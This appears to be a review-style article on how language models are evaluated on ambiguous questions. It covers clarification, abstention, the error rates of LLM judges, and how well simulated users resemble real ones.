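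One-intent accuracy is lower than any-intent accuracy by 16.5 points for Gemini and 10.1 for Qwen3-8B. The difference comes from answers that fit a listed interpretation other than the chosen one. Some of these answers would disappoint a real user, but others, like "five seconds" for the Jeopardy question, are marked wrong only because a different interpretation was drawn at random. The gap therefore overstates the harm of not asking a clarifying question.

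Gemini's any-intent score is also 6.9 points above its score with the oracle. Answering any one of several interpretations is easier than answering a particular one, because a model can pick the interpretation it has learned most about. Models sometimes do this even when they are given the rewritten question. When the researchers rescored the answers given with the oracle by the any-intent rule, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 33.7% to 40.3%. So on roughly 7% of questions, it was given one interpretation but its answer fitted another. Baan and colleagues suggest that a model's preference for one interpretation can be strong enough to override the wording of the question. The same preference could also override a user's reply to a clarifying question.

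### Clarify, abstain or answer

The same researchers then tried to make models ask clarifying questions when they should. In their method, Belief-Augmented Generation, the model first drafts ten answers to the question, with some randomness in each attempt. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, the ten drafts, and instructions for choosing how to reply. If the drafts agree, it should answer. If they reflect different interpretations of the question, it should ask the user which one is meant. If they contradict each other on the facts, it should abstain.

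In the fuller version of the method, the model again writes ten drafts after the simulated user replies, and it answers only if more than 70% of them support the same claim. In the Game of Thrones conversation, nine of Qwen3-14B's ten new drafts named Natalie Dormer and one named "Natalie Dreyfuss", so the model answered.

Baan and colleagues tested three wordings of the prompt on each model. With the best wording, one-intent accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 points over ordinary single-shot answers and was 15.1 points higher than with the oracle. It is odd that models did so much better by asking what the user meant than by being told, as they are with the oracle. Qwen3-8B reached 60.2% by asking, compared with 33.7% with the oracle.

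This happens because the accuracy figures leave out every question on which the model abstained, while the oracle has to answer all 1,832. Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 331 of 1,000 questions correctly, its ordinary rate. If it instead declined 400 of them, it would lose about 34 correct answers, since its ordinary answers were right 8.6% of the time on the questions it declined in the first round. It would then have 297 right out of 600, or 49.5%. Its accuracy would have risen by 16 points even though it had learned nothing and answered fewer questions correctly.

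Enough abstentions would cancel the lead over the oracle. Qwen3-8B is right on 60.2% of the questions it answers, so it must answer at least 56% of all questions to give as many correct answers as the oracle did. Gemini's best result was 69.8%, against the oracle's 68.7%, so it gives fewer correct answers than the oracle if it declines more than about 1.6% of questions. A like-for-like comparison would let the oracle abstain too, or report correct answers as a share of all questions alongside the share of questions attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, reports both kinds of figure, on the grounds that ordinary accuracy rewards guessing and accuracy on attempted questions rewards hedging.

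The choice of the best wording also flatters the method. Qwen3-8B scored 60.2% with one prompt, 45.0% with another and 40.8% with the third.

Still, the models' choices were sensible. The next table groups the questions by what each model did in the first round, with results averaged over the three prompts. The accuracy columns show how often the model's ordinary single-shot answers to those questions were right.

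| Model | Accuracy where it answered | Accuracy where it clarified | Accuracy where it abstained | Ambiguous, where it answered | Ambiguous, where it clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 33.5% | 19.5% | 53.6% | 63.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.0% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 51.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.5% | 16.5% | 12.2% | 53.7% | 61.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 45.8% | 28.7% | 31.5% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
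| Qwen3-8B | 57.2% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 36.9% | 13.9% | 11.1% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

All six models answered directly when they were most likely to be right. They were much worse at distinguishing ambiguous questions from ones they lacked the knowledge to answer. The questions for which Qwen3-8B asked for clarification were hardly more likely to be ambiguous than those it answered, and even for Gemini the difference was only about ten points. When drafts named different actors for the same part, models sometimes invented film adaptations to explain the disagreement, then asked which adaptation the user meant.

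Baan and colleagues also found that answering, clarifying and abstaining all contributed to the improvement in accuracy. For the two Qwen models, most of the gain came from abstaining, while for Gemini the contributions were more even.

A separate measurement avoids the problem of excluded questions. The researchers grouped the ten drafts for each question by answer and calculated the entropy, which measures how widely the drafts are spread across answers. If *p* is the share of drafts that give a particular answer, entropy is the sum of −*p* × ln *p* over all the answers. It is zero when all ten drafts give the same answer, and 0.69 when five name Merry Clayton and five name Lisa Fischer. If nine out of ten named Lisa Fischer after the user mentioned the tour, entropy would be 0.33, a fall of 53%.

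After a clarifying exchange, entropy fell by an average of 54% for Gemini, 14% to 20% for the four models in between, and 1.7% for OLMo3-7B. The models rank in nearly the same order by their gains from the oracle, which supports the view that clarification helps models in proportion to what they know. However, entropy measures only agreement, so it can be low even when all ten drafts name the wrong singer.

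### How often the judge is wrong

All these accuracy figures depend on Gemini's verdicts. Baan and colleagues checked 30 of the verdicts by hand and found one mistake, which gives their figure of 97% correct. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The check covered only single-shot answers from OLMo2-13B, not answers given after a clarifying question. Gemini also graded its own answers, so it is safer to compare its scores across conditions than to compare them with other models' scores.

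The judge made its single mistake on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The experimenters took the question to be about the cast of the 2003 film, but the assistant took it to be about the characters in the story and said that they have no names. The judge relied on its own knowledge to accept this answer, despite the instruction in its prompt to treat the reference as the truth.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this failure by replacing reference answers with false ones and asking 13 models to grade replies against them. On questions from NQ-open, AmbigQA's source, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 96.9% to 83.9% when the false reference was plausible. It fell by 37 points when the false reference was a random name of the right type. The usual error was to reject a reply that matched the reference. A firmer instruction reduced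 the 37-point drop to 22.5 points, but asking the judge to reason step by step increased it slightly, to 40.3 points.

A judge's knowledge can also conflict with the reference in AmbigQA without any tampering. A judge that associates Gimme Shelter with Merry Clayton may not accept a reference that gives only Lisa Fischer. The results with plausible replacements are the better guide to how often this happens, since a reference for an unusual interpretation is rarely absurd. Newer judges also seem much less prone to this problem. GPT-5 lost only 1.2 points with plausible replacements and 2.8 with random ones. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may grow in stronger models, because conflicting information disrupted GPT-5.2 the most in its experiments. This is weaker evidence than the direct result for GPT-5, because the paper tested judging on only 50 examples and the disagreement it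 reports there concerns GPT-4o.

A judge can also follow the reference faithfully and still give the wrong verdict. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had annotators fact-check 400 answers without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in an existing dataset, by comparison with its references, were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked right were incorrect. Three language-model judges that saw the references rejected 16% to 20% of correct answers and accepted 3% to 7% of wrong ones. These figures are compatible with the 97% because they measure whether the verdict was true, while the 97% measures whether the judge applied the reference properly.

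Their remedy combines their scoring form with evidence from Wikipedia. Its error on correct answers was 8.2%, compared with 11.5% for the form without the evidence and 16% to 20% for the three judges that saw only the references. The method would need adapting for one-intent scoring, because evidence gathered from the original Gimme Shelter question could support both singers, and the judge would have no reason to reject the one the user didn't mean.

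Some reference answers were correct when annotators wrote them but are now out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Benchmarks Age* that by July 2025 this had happened to 24% of the questions in Natural Questions whose answers change over time. Seven of the eight models they tested would each have been marked wrong for giving the current answer on 10% to 16% of the time-sensitive questions. The rate for the eighth, GPT-4o mini, was 24%, but this may be inflated because the model also helped to extract the answers treated as current.

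AmbigQA's answer lists often go out of date because they lack a newer interpretation. For the question of who chairs the African Union Commission, the dataset lists the people who took office in 2008, 2012 and 2017. All three entries are still true, but a model that names a later chair fails even the any-intent rule. A classifier flagged about 30% of Baan and colleagues' questions as time-sensitive, including some with fixed answers, such as who played James Bond in Licence to Kill. Without the flagged questions, every accuracy score rose by a few points and the differences between conditions stayed about the same.

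Hedging is more worrying because it could affect some conditions more than others. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers whose correctness people had already checked. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form but only 73.7% once they were hedged. The acceptance rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo became slightly more lenient. Human graders' accuracy barely changed, going from 87.3% to 87.0%. All five judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has shown that current ones share the bias.

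Judges can also be too lenient with evasive replies. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of Korean factual questions, found that its judge too often labelled irrelevant or garbled replies "not attempted" instead of "incorrect". The judge agreed with human experts on this distinction in 75% of cases, and in 98% after the researchers added examples of the mistake to its prompt. Such errors would raise a model's score on tests that leave unattempted questions out of the accuracy, as Baan and colleagues' test does.

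If a judge's error rates are the same in all conditions, its errors only shrink the differences between them. When a judge rejects a share *s* of correct answers and accepts a share *t* of wrong ones, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *s* − *t*. Feng and colleagues found *s* = 0.198 and *t* = 0.027 for a yes-or-no judge. At those rates, Gemini's measured gain of 9.6 points from the oracle would correspond to a true gain of about 12.

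A judge's errors are harder to correct for when they affect direct answers and answers given after a clarifying question unequally. An assistant that answers the Gimme Shelter question directly has good reason to hedge, but one that has asked and learned that the user means the tour can just say "Lisa Fischer". A judge that penalises hedging would make asking look more valuable than it is.

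## How the simulated user shapes the score

A judge grades only the conversation, and the simulated user writes half of it. If the simulated user is assigned the tour version of the Gimme Shelter question, "I mean the live shows" is a good reply to a clarifying question. "I mean Lisa Fischer" gives the answer away, and "I mean the Rolling Stones song" doesn't clarify which version the user means. Withholding the reference answer from the simulated user doesn't fully prevent leaks, because the model may have learned the singer's name in training.

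### An early version

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) simulated the user by giving a language model the unambiguous version of an ambiguous question. Researchers had simulated users for dialogue systems before, but to their knowledge Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar were the first to do it this way. They made 200 pairs of questions from TriviaQA by removing one piece of information from each original. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?"

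The assistant, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was given only the vague question. If it classified the question as ambiguous, it wrote a clarifying question. Another model, which had the full question in its prompt, replied, and the assistant then answered based on the whole exchange. Kuhn and colleagues called the replying model an oracle, but it acted as a simulated user, unlike the disambiguation oracle in Baan and colleagues' test.

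Each question lacked only one fact, so the model simulating the user could hardly give away the answer. The reply "Judi Dench", for example, supplied the missing name without revealing where she was born. Leaks become a bigger problem when the assistant can ask several questions or when the simulated user also comments on its answers.

### Three ways to build the user

The simplest design gives a model the secret interpretation and lets it word its own replies, limited only by its instructions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote a typical free-form prompt by combining instructions that earlier simulated users shared. The model receives the original question, the conversation so far and a list of preferences that together single out one interpretation. If the assistant asks a question, the model replies from the relevant preference or says that it has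 none. If the assistant gives an answer, the model checks it against the preferences, then either thanks the assistant and stops or points out what is wrong and asks for another attempt.

Dutta and colleagues also built a restricted user, which can state only the preferences on its list. They derived the lists from the datasets' own rewritten questions and required that removing any item would make the question ambiguous again. The lists average 1.26 items per interpretation on AmbigQA. For the singer question, the only item could be "on tour". If the assistant asks "record or live?", the user replies "on tour". If it asks something irrelevant, such as which album the user prefers, the user tells it to use its best judgment. If it answers "Merry Clayton" without asking anything, the user also replies "on tour", and the assistant can try again.

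In both designs, a conversation can last ten turns, so an assistant that guesses wrong usually loses a turn but can still get the question right. This makes guessing much less risky than in Baan and colleagues' test, where the first answer is final.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, have one model play the user and grade the answer. Their benchmark, AskBench, takes complete questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, removes details and keeps a checklist of what is missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. Each conversation then follows these steps:

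1. The assistant replies to the incomplete question.
2. The second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, decides whether the reply is a clarifying question or a final answer.
3. If it is a final answer, Qwen grades it against the reference answer, and the conversation ends.
4. If it is a question, Qwen switches to a prompt that tells it to act as the user, answer only what the assistant asked and volunteer nothing.
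5. The assistant replies again. It has three turns, and the last must be an answer.

The checklist makes errors easier to diagnose because it shows whether the assistant had obtained the missing facts before it answered. But combining the roles means that if Qwen misclassifies a tentative question as an answer, it both ends the conversation and marks the question as wrong.

Zhao and colleagues checked 50 conversations with two other judges. Each pair of judges agreed 96% to 98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60% to 80% of the time on how to score earlier turns. They also tried two other models as the simulated user, and the replies were about as similar in meaning and preserved numbers about as well as the original model's. This is mildly reassuring, though similar replies don't guarantee similar accuracy.

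The choice of simulated user matters little if the assistant rarely asks it anything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the incomplete AskBench questions correctly, but it gave only 12.4% of its answers after obtaining all the missing details. In a stricter version, the assistant had two turns and could use the first only to ask a clarifying question. Gemini's accuracy fell to 5.5%, largely because it kept answering immediately.

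### One assistant, four scores

Dutta and colleagues then measured how much the simulated user affects the score. The assistant was always OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Either GPT-5 or Phi-4, a much smaller open model from Microsoft, simulated the user. They ran 600 conversations with each type of user, half with an instruction to clarify every ambiguity and half without. A turn is one message from the assistant and the user's response.

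| | Free-form user, GPT-5 | Restricted user, GPT-5 | Free-form user, Phi-4 | Restricted user, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-5.4 | 63.2% | 61.7% | 45.4% | 62.2% |
| Standard deviation between runs, in points | 6.9 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.98 | 2.23 | 2.56 | 3.02 |
| User accepted a wrong answer | 5.3% | 1.0% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| User invented something | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | 0% |
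| User disclosed too much | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Phi-4 as the simulated user lowered the assistant's accuracy by 17.8 points when the user was free-form, but changed it by only half a point when the user was restricted. Someone who saw only the 45.4% accuracy with the free-form Phi-4 user would think GPT-5.4 a far worse assistant than it is. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because accuracy with that user varied so much between runs, which is itself a serious flaw in an evaluation.

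The simulated user's inventions probably explain much of the drop. These include claims that the assistant had done something it had not, and complaints unrelated to any preference. An assistant that takes such a complaint seriously may abandon a correct answer. Phi-4 also accepted more wrong answers than GPT-5 did, perhaps because it knows less. For example, a user whose only preference is "on tour" can't rule out Merry Clayton without knowing who toured with the band. But even if every additional invention and wrong acceptance had prevented a correct answer, the two together would explain only about 13 of the 18 points.

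Leaks affect the score in the opposite direction. If the user replies "I mean Lisa Fischer", the assistant can repeat the name and finish on its next turn, which makes it look accurate and efficient. A user who accepts a wrong answer also shortens the conversation, but lowers accuracy. The effects of these two errors on accuracy can partly cancel out, so the similar accuracy with the two GPT-5 users doesn't show that the free-form one behaved well.

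Dutta and colleagues attribute the shorter conversations with the free-form user mainly to leaks, but their figures suggest that leaks are only part of the explanation. With GPT-5 as the driver, free-form conversations were 0.25 turns shorter on average, while over-disclosure was only 1.4 percentage points more common. For leaks alone to explain the difference, each additional one would have to save about 18 turns, in a test that allows ten. If the additional wrong acceptances are also counted, each error would still have to save more than four turns, which is longer than the average conversation. A free-form user may also save time in ways that don't count as over-disclosure, such as mentioning two preferences when the assistant asked about one, or giving a useful reply to a loosely worded question that the restricted user would answer with "best judgment".

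A language model judged how often each error occurred, and the results pool AmbigQA with two datasets about database queries and charts. These results are strong evidence that the restricted user gives repeatable scores, but they don't show that people would produce a score near 62%. Dutta and colleagues say they want to control what the assistant learns and are not trying to imitate real users.

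### Vague, mistaken and impatient users

The restricted user always knows what it wants, never contradicts itself and never loses patience. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants with less ideal users. It collects 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question, and uses language models to write replies for six user personas. The assistant reads the conversation and must either answer or ask another question. At this point, it should answer only the precise user and the one who refuses to clarify.

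In the table, the user has asked for a three-day trip, and the assistant has asked about the destination, dates, budget and activities. The example replies are shortened, and the accuracy figures cover all the requests.

| Persona | Example reply | Right move | Average accuracy of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, March 12–14, $800, temples | Answer | 66% | 37–97% |
| Vague | Somewhere in Japan, early spring | Ask | 77% | 37–96% |
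| Off-topic | Is Japan safe right now? | Ask | 84% | 60–96% |
| Contradictory | Keep it cheap; no, make it fancy | Ask | 79% | 42–97% |
| Factually wrong | Kyoto, near the Eiffel Tower | Ask | 73% | 39–94% |
| Refusing | Just make the plan | Answer | 44% | 15–73% |

Models did worst with the user who refused to clarify. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice in 14.5% of these conversations, so it nearly always asked another question after the user had declined to answer one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept asking questions after most of the precise replies it received. Testing only with a simulated user who patiently answers every question would hide how annoying this is.

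The mix of personas also determines which model scores highest. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest average, 77.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest, 57.9%. But Qwen tends to answer no matter what the user says, so it scores 96.6% with precise users, compared with Llama's 70.4%. If more than about 52% of users were precise and the rest were spread evenly over the other personas, Qwen would score higher than Llama. Luo and colleagues give all six personas equal weight, which is useful for finding weaknesses but probably makes people seem more difficult than they are.

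They also report that performance drops sharply as conversations get longer. GPT-4.1, for instance, falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. But for all ten models, the second-turn figure is within a percentage point of the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the model's average over the six personas. For GPT-4.1, that product is 0.777 × 0.721, or 56.0%. A second decision therefore seems to count as correct only if the first was also correct. If so, most of this drop comes from the scoring and not from the longer conversation.

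The replies in ClarifyMT-Bench are prewritten, so they can't respond to the question the assistant would have asked. This makes the test repeatable, but it measures whether a model decides to ask, not whether its question gets useful information out of a difficult user. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for software projects, uses a live simulated user with personas based on records of real developers working with coding agents. These personas include a vague requester, a nitpicking expert and someone who changes their mind.

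A user can also be sure of something false. Half of the questions in AskBench contain an inserted mistake that is stated confidently, such as the claim that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. In the published example, the assistant corrects the error, and the simulated user immediately concedes that it may have confused metformin with another drug, whereas some real people would argue.

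*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies at points in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulated user pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended more on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21% of correct challenges and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for people. Another GPT-based user and two based on Claude reacted to challenges and endorsements more like people did, so the problem depends on the model.

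This difference matters in tests where the user comments on answers. If a simulated user notices the assistant's mistakes twice as often as a person would, an assistant that guesses gets more chances to recover than it would in real use.

### Comparisons with real people

Two studies replaced the simulated user with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer-service requests such as returns and flight changes. In one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.2 was the assistant and completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%.

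The simulated users made the job easier by being polite and providing information early. A typical person opened by asking for help with a return and giving a first name, while a simulated user also gave its surname, email address, order number and order date. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a test like AmbigQA, the experimenters fix the opening question, but the simulated user can still volunteer everything in its first reply.

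More capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users. The researchers scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to people, and the best reached 76.0, compared with 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. A prompt based on their findings made some of GPT-5 mini's habits more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did no better.

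*Lost in Simulation* tested GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's retail tasks, changing only the model that played the user. The assistant's success rate varied from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a pool of 18. The pool had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the assistant never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it always completed.

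The simulated success rate on this pool was therefore 50% by design, and the rate with US participants was 45.2%. The errors were larger at individual levels of simulated success, and they went in both directions. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks that always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. The average gap across the levels was 15.1 points. Some of the error on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact of how they were selected, since a task chosen because it failed five times in a row will sometimes succeed on a sixth try. That can't easily explain the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks.

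The simulated user also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

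The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who was at fault. The assistant alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. When the user was a person, that person caused 62.2% of the failures, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who relied on simulation would therefore spend too much time on the assistant's execution errors and too little on helping it cope with confused customers.

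The people in both studies were also role-playing from written instructions about what to buy or return. *SimulatorArena*, by Dou and colleagues, came closer to ordinary use by letting 107 crowd workers choose a maths problem or document topic that interested them. The results suggest that turn counts depend heavily on how much the user writes. In maths tutoring, people wrote 15.5 words per message and took 7.8 turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user with a basic prompt, wrote 87.6 words per message and took 5.8 turns. When it was told to think before each message and keep its messages short, it wrote 21.4 words and took 9.7 turns. With the profiles that best matched people's ratings, it wrote 23.5 words and took 8.2 turns.

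### When simulation is worth using

The strongest argument for simulated users is their price. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 per tutoring conversation with a person and about nine cents per simulated one. The human conversations covered nine assistants and cost about $10,000 in total. With simulated users, the researchers could then test 18 assistants on the same problems with the same user profiles. Recruiting the same people again for every new model would be impractical, and they would remember the problems.

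Kuhn and colleagues add that studies with people can require ethics approval and are hard for outsiders to check. With a simulated user, anyone can inspect the prompt and run it again. Dutta and colleagues found that free-form users vary between runs, which makes rerunning them a weaker check, but their restricted user is largely reproducible.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work that finds prompted models more predictable, cooperative and organised than people, which makes them unusually easy partners for an assistant. A restricted user doesn't leak or invent information, but it is even more predictable, so the test becomes more repeatable and less realistic. A restricted user is the better choice for testing whether an assistant can identify and use a missing fact, but a claim about how often an assistant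 would satisfy its customers needs evidence from people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing many assistants with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. Getting the same result with several simulated users makes it less likely that the result depends on one model, but the simulated users may all be too cooperative in the same way. For ambiguous questions, the human check should take fairly little effort. Each participant would need only a question and a secret interpretation, and most conversations would end in two or three turns, whereas the tutoring and writing sessions took more than 20 minutes on average.

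## Whether a model asks at all

A simulated user can clarify a question only if the assistant asks, and most models rarely ask. They may not notice that a question is ambiguous, or they may notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie tried to distinguish between these explanations.

### Noticing ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 not, and evaluated ten models in three settings. In the first, they measured how accurately the models answered the questions, with or without Wikipedia passages on the subject. In the second, the models only had to judge whether each question was ambiguous. For the third, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano checked whether each reply from the first setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

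The first two columns below show how often each model called a question ambiguous without seeing the passages. The last two show how often its replies to ambiguous questions included a clarifying question.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: unambiguous questions | Asked, no passages | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
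| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

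Eight of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". All the models named were old when the paper appeared in May 2026. One appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models where the text lists Claude 3.5, so it is unclear which versions produced the Claude results.

The models recognize ambiguity less well than the first column suggests, because six of the ten also called more than half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the unambiguous ones, barely better than flagging at random. GPT-4o flagged 65% of the questions that annotators had rewritten to leave only one interpretation. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of recognition, and it never exceeds 25 points. The models asked few clarifying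 questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku asked them slightly more often about unambiguous questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and made eight of the ten models less likely to ask about them. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking them for other interpretations. In their results, the gap between the two flagging rates widened with passages for nine of the ten models, and for Haiku it rose from 7 points to 25, which suggests that the passages also helped models recognise ambiguity.

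Small differences between the asking rates mean little, because GPT-5 nano labeled the replies inconsistently. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. At least 99.2% should then count as "only answered", but GPT-5 nano gave that label to only 91.7%. These inconsistencies affect a larger share of replies than clarifying questions do for any model. Even if every inconsistently labeled reply contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than a tenth of the time.

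### When asking pays

A low rate of asking is a fault only if asking would have helped. Four quantities determine this in a simple case:

- *p* is the chance that the model's best guess is the intended interpretation.
- *q* is the chance that a clarifying question reveals the intended interpretation.
- *k* is the chance that the model knows the answer once it has the right interpretation.
- *c* is the cost of asking, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct answer.

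A model that answers at once is right with probability *kp*. A model that asks learns the interpretation with probability *q*, and otherwise falls back on its guess. Asking is therefore worth

*k*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*) − *c*.

Subtracting *kp* leaves *kq*(1 − *p*) − *c*, so the model should ask when

*kq*(1 − *p*) > *c*.

Suppose *k* is 0.7, *q* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1. If a question has three equally likely interpretations, *p* is 1/3, so asking is worth 0.55 and answering is worth 0.23. If nine users in ten mean the same thing, *p* is 0.9, so asking is worth 0.59 and answering is worth 0.63. The two are worth the same when *p* is about 0.84.

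For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the model asks at most one question, always ends by giving a single answer, and knows the answers to all the interpretations equally well. It also assumes that a wrong answer is worth nothing but does no harm. If a wrong answer does harm *h*, in the same units, the condition becomes (1 + *h*)*kq*(1 − *p*) > *c*, and asking is worthwhile even at a *p* of 0.9 once *h* exceeds about 0.6.

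Another assumption is that the user can't correct a wrong guess. If the user always notices a wrong guess, and a correction carries the same penalty and works as well as a reply to a clarifying question, guessing first is better by *cp*, because the penalty applies only when the guess is wrong. Its value is then 0.59 when *p* is 1/3 and 0.68 when *p* is 0.9. But users don't always notice. Someone who asks who sang on Gimme Shelter may not be able to tell that "Merry Clayton" answers a different question from the one they meant.

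Tests built on AmbigQA probably set *p* too low because they draw the intended interpretation at random. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 points when every listed interpretation had equal weight, but by only 10.0 points, from 51.8% to 61.8%, when they used the interpretation that matched the original Natural Questions answer. The people who recorded those answers were not the searchers, but the interpretation they first thought of is a better guide to what the searcher meant than a random draw. With a gain of 10 points, always asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a question is less than a tenth of the credit for a correct answer.

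### Intent-Sim

A model doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it. One approach is to sample several answers and ask for clarification when they differ, but answers can differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model is making things up. Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, samples what the user might mean instead:

1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. It then plays the user and writes ten replies, with some randomness.
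3. A smaller language model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups, the measure of spread that Baan and colleagues applied to draft answers. The higher the entropy, the stronger the case for asking.

Given the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the published example, 80% of the simulated replies were "awards won" and 20% were "nominations", which gives an entropy of 0.50. If real users would split the same way, a model that gives the number of awards won without asking will satisfy 80% of them.

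Zhang and Choi tested whether Intent-Sim picks out the questions on which clarification turns a wrong answer into a right one. They scored it by the chance that it ranks such a question above one that clarification wouldn't fix, so random ranking scores 0.5. On AmbigQA, it scored 0.628 with GPT-3, 0.570 with Llama 2 13B and 0.501 with Llama 2 7B. Measuring the spread of sampled answers scored 0.625, 0.552 and 0.532 with the same models. Intent-Sim did better on some other tasks, but on ambiguous questions it had no clear advantage over the simpler method.

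Even so, a model can use a weak signal to avoid asking many clarifying questions. When GPT-3 asked for clarification on only the 30% of questions that Intent-Sim ranked highest, it got 49% of the improvement it would get from asking about all of them. These results assume good clarifying questions, because GPT-3.5 was given the full list of interpretations when it wrote them.

Intent-Sim estimates how uncertain the user's intention is but ignores *k* and *c*. It can therefore recommend a question about a subject the model has no information about, or one whose reply wouldn't change the answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives an example from AmbigQA, which lists six rewritten versions of "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" Four of them are about who wrote or produced the song, and the answer to all four is Jim Steinman. Asking whether the user means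 the writer or the producer would reduce the uncertainty but leave the answer unchanged.

### Value-of-information reasoning

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, avoid such questions by estimating how much the reply would improve the answer. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. On ambiguous questions, a language model goes through these steps at each turn:

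1. It proposes five things the user might mean and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts an answer, scores the draft against each possible meaning and takes the weighted average. This is the value of answering now.
3. It writes five candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five meanings, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
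4. It subtracts the cost of the messages and asks the best question if the result exceeds the value of answering now. Otherwise it answers.

If the user can correct the answer, the method adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering. It penalizes a message only when it exceeds a word limit, and the penalty then rises with the message's length.

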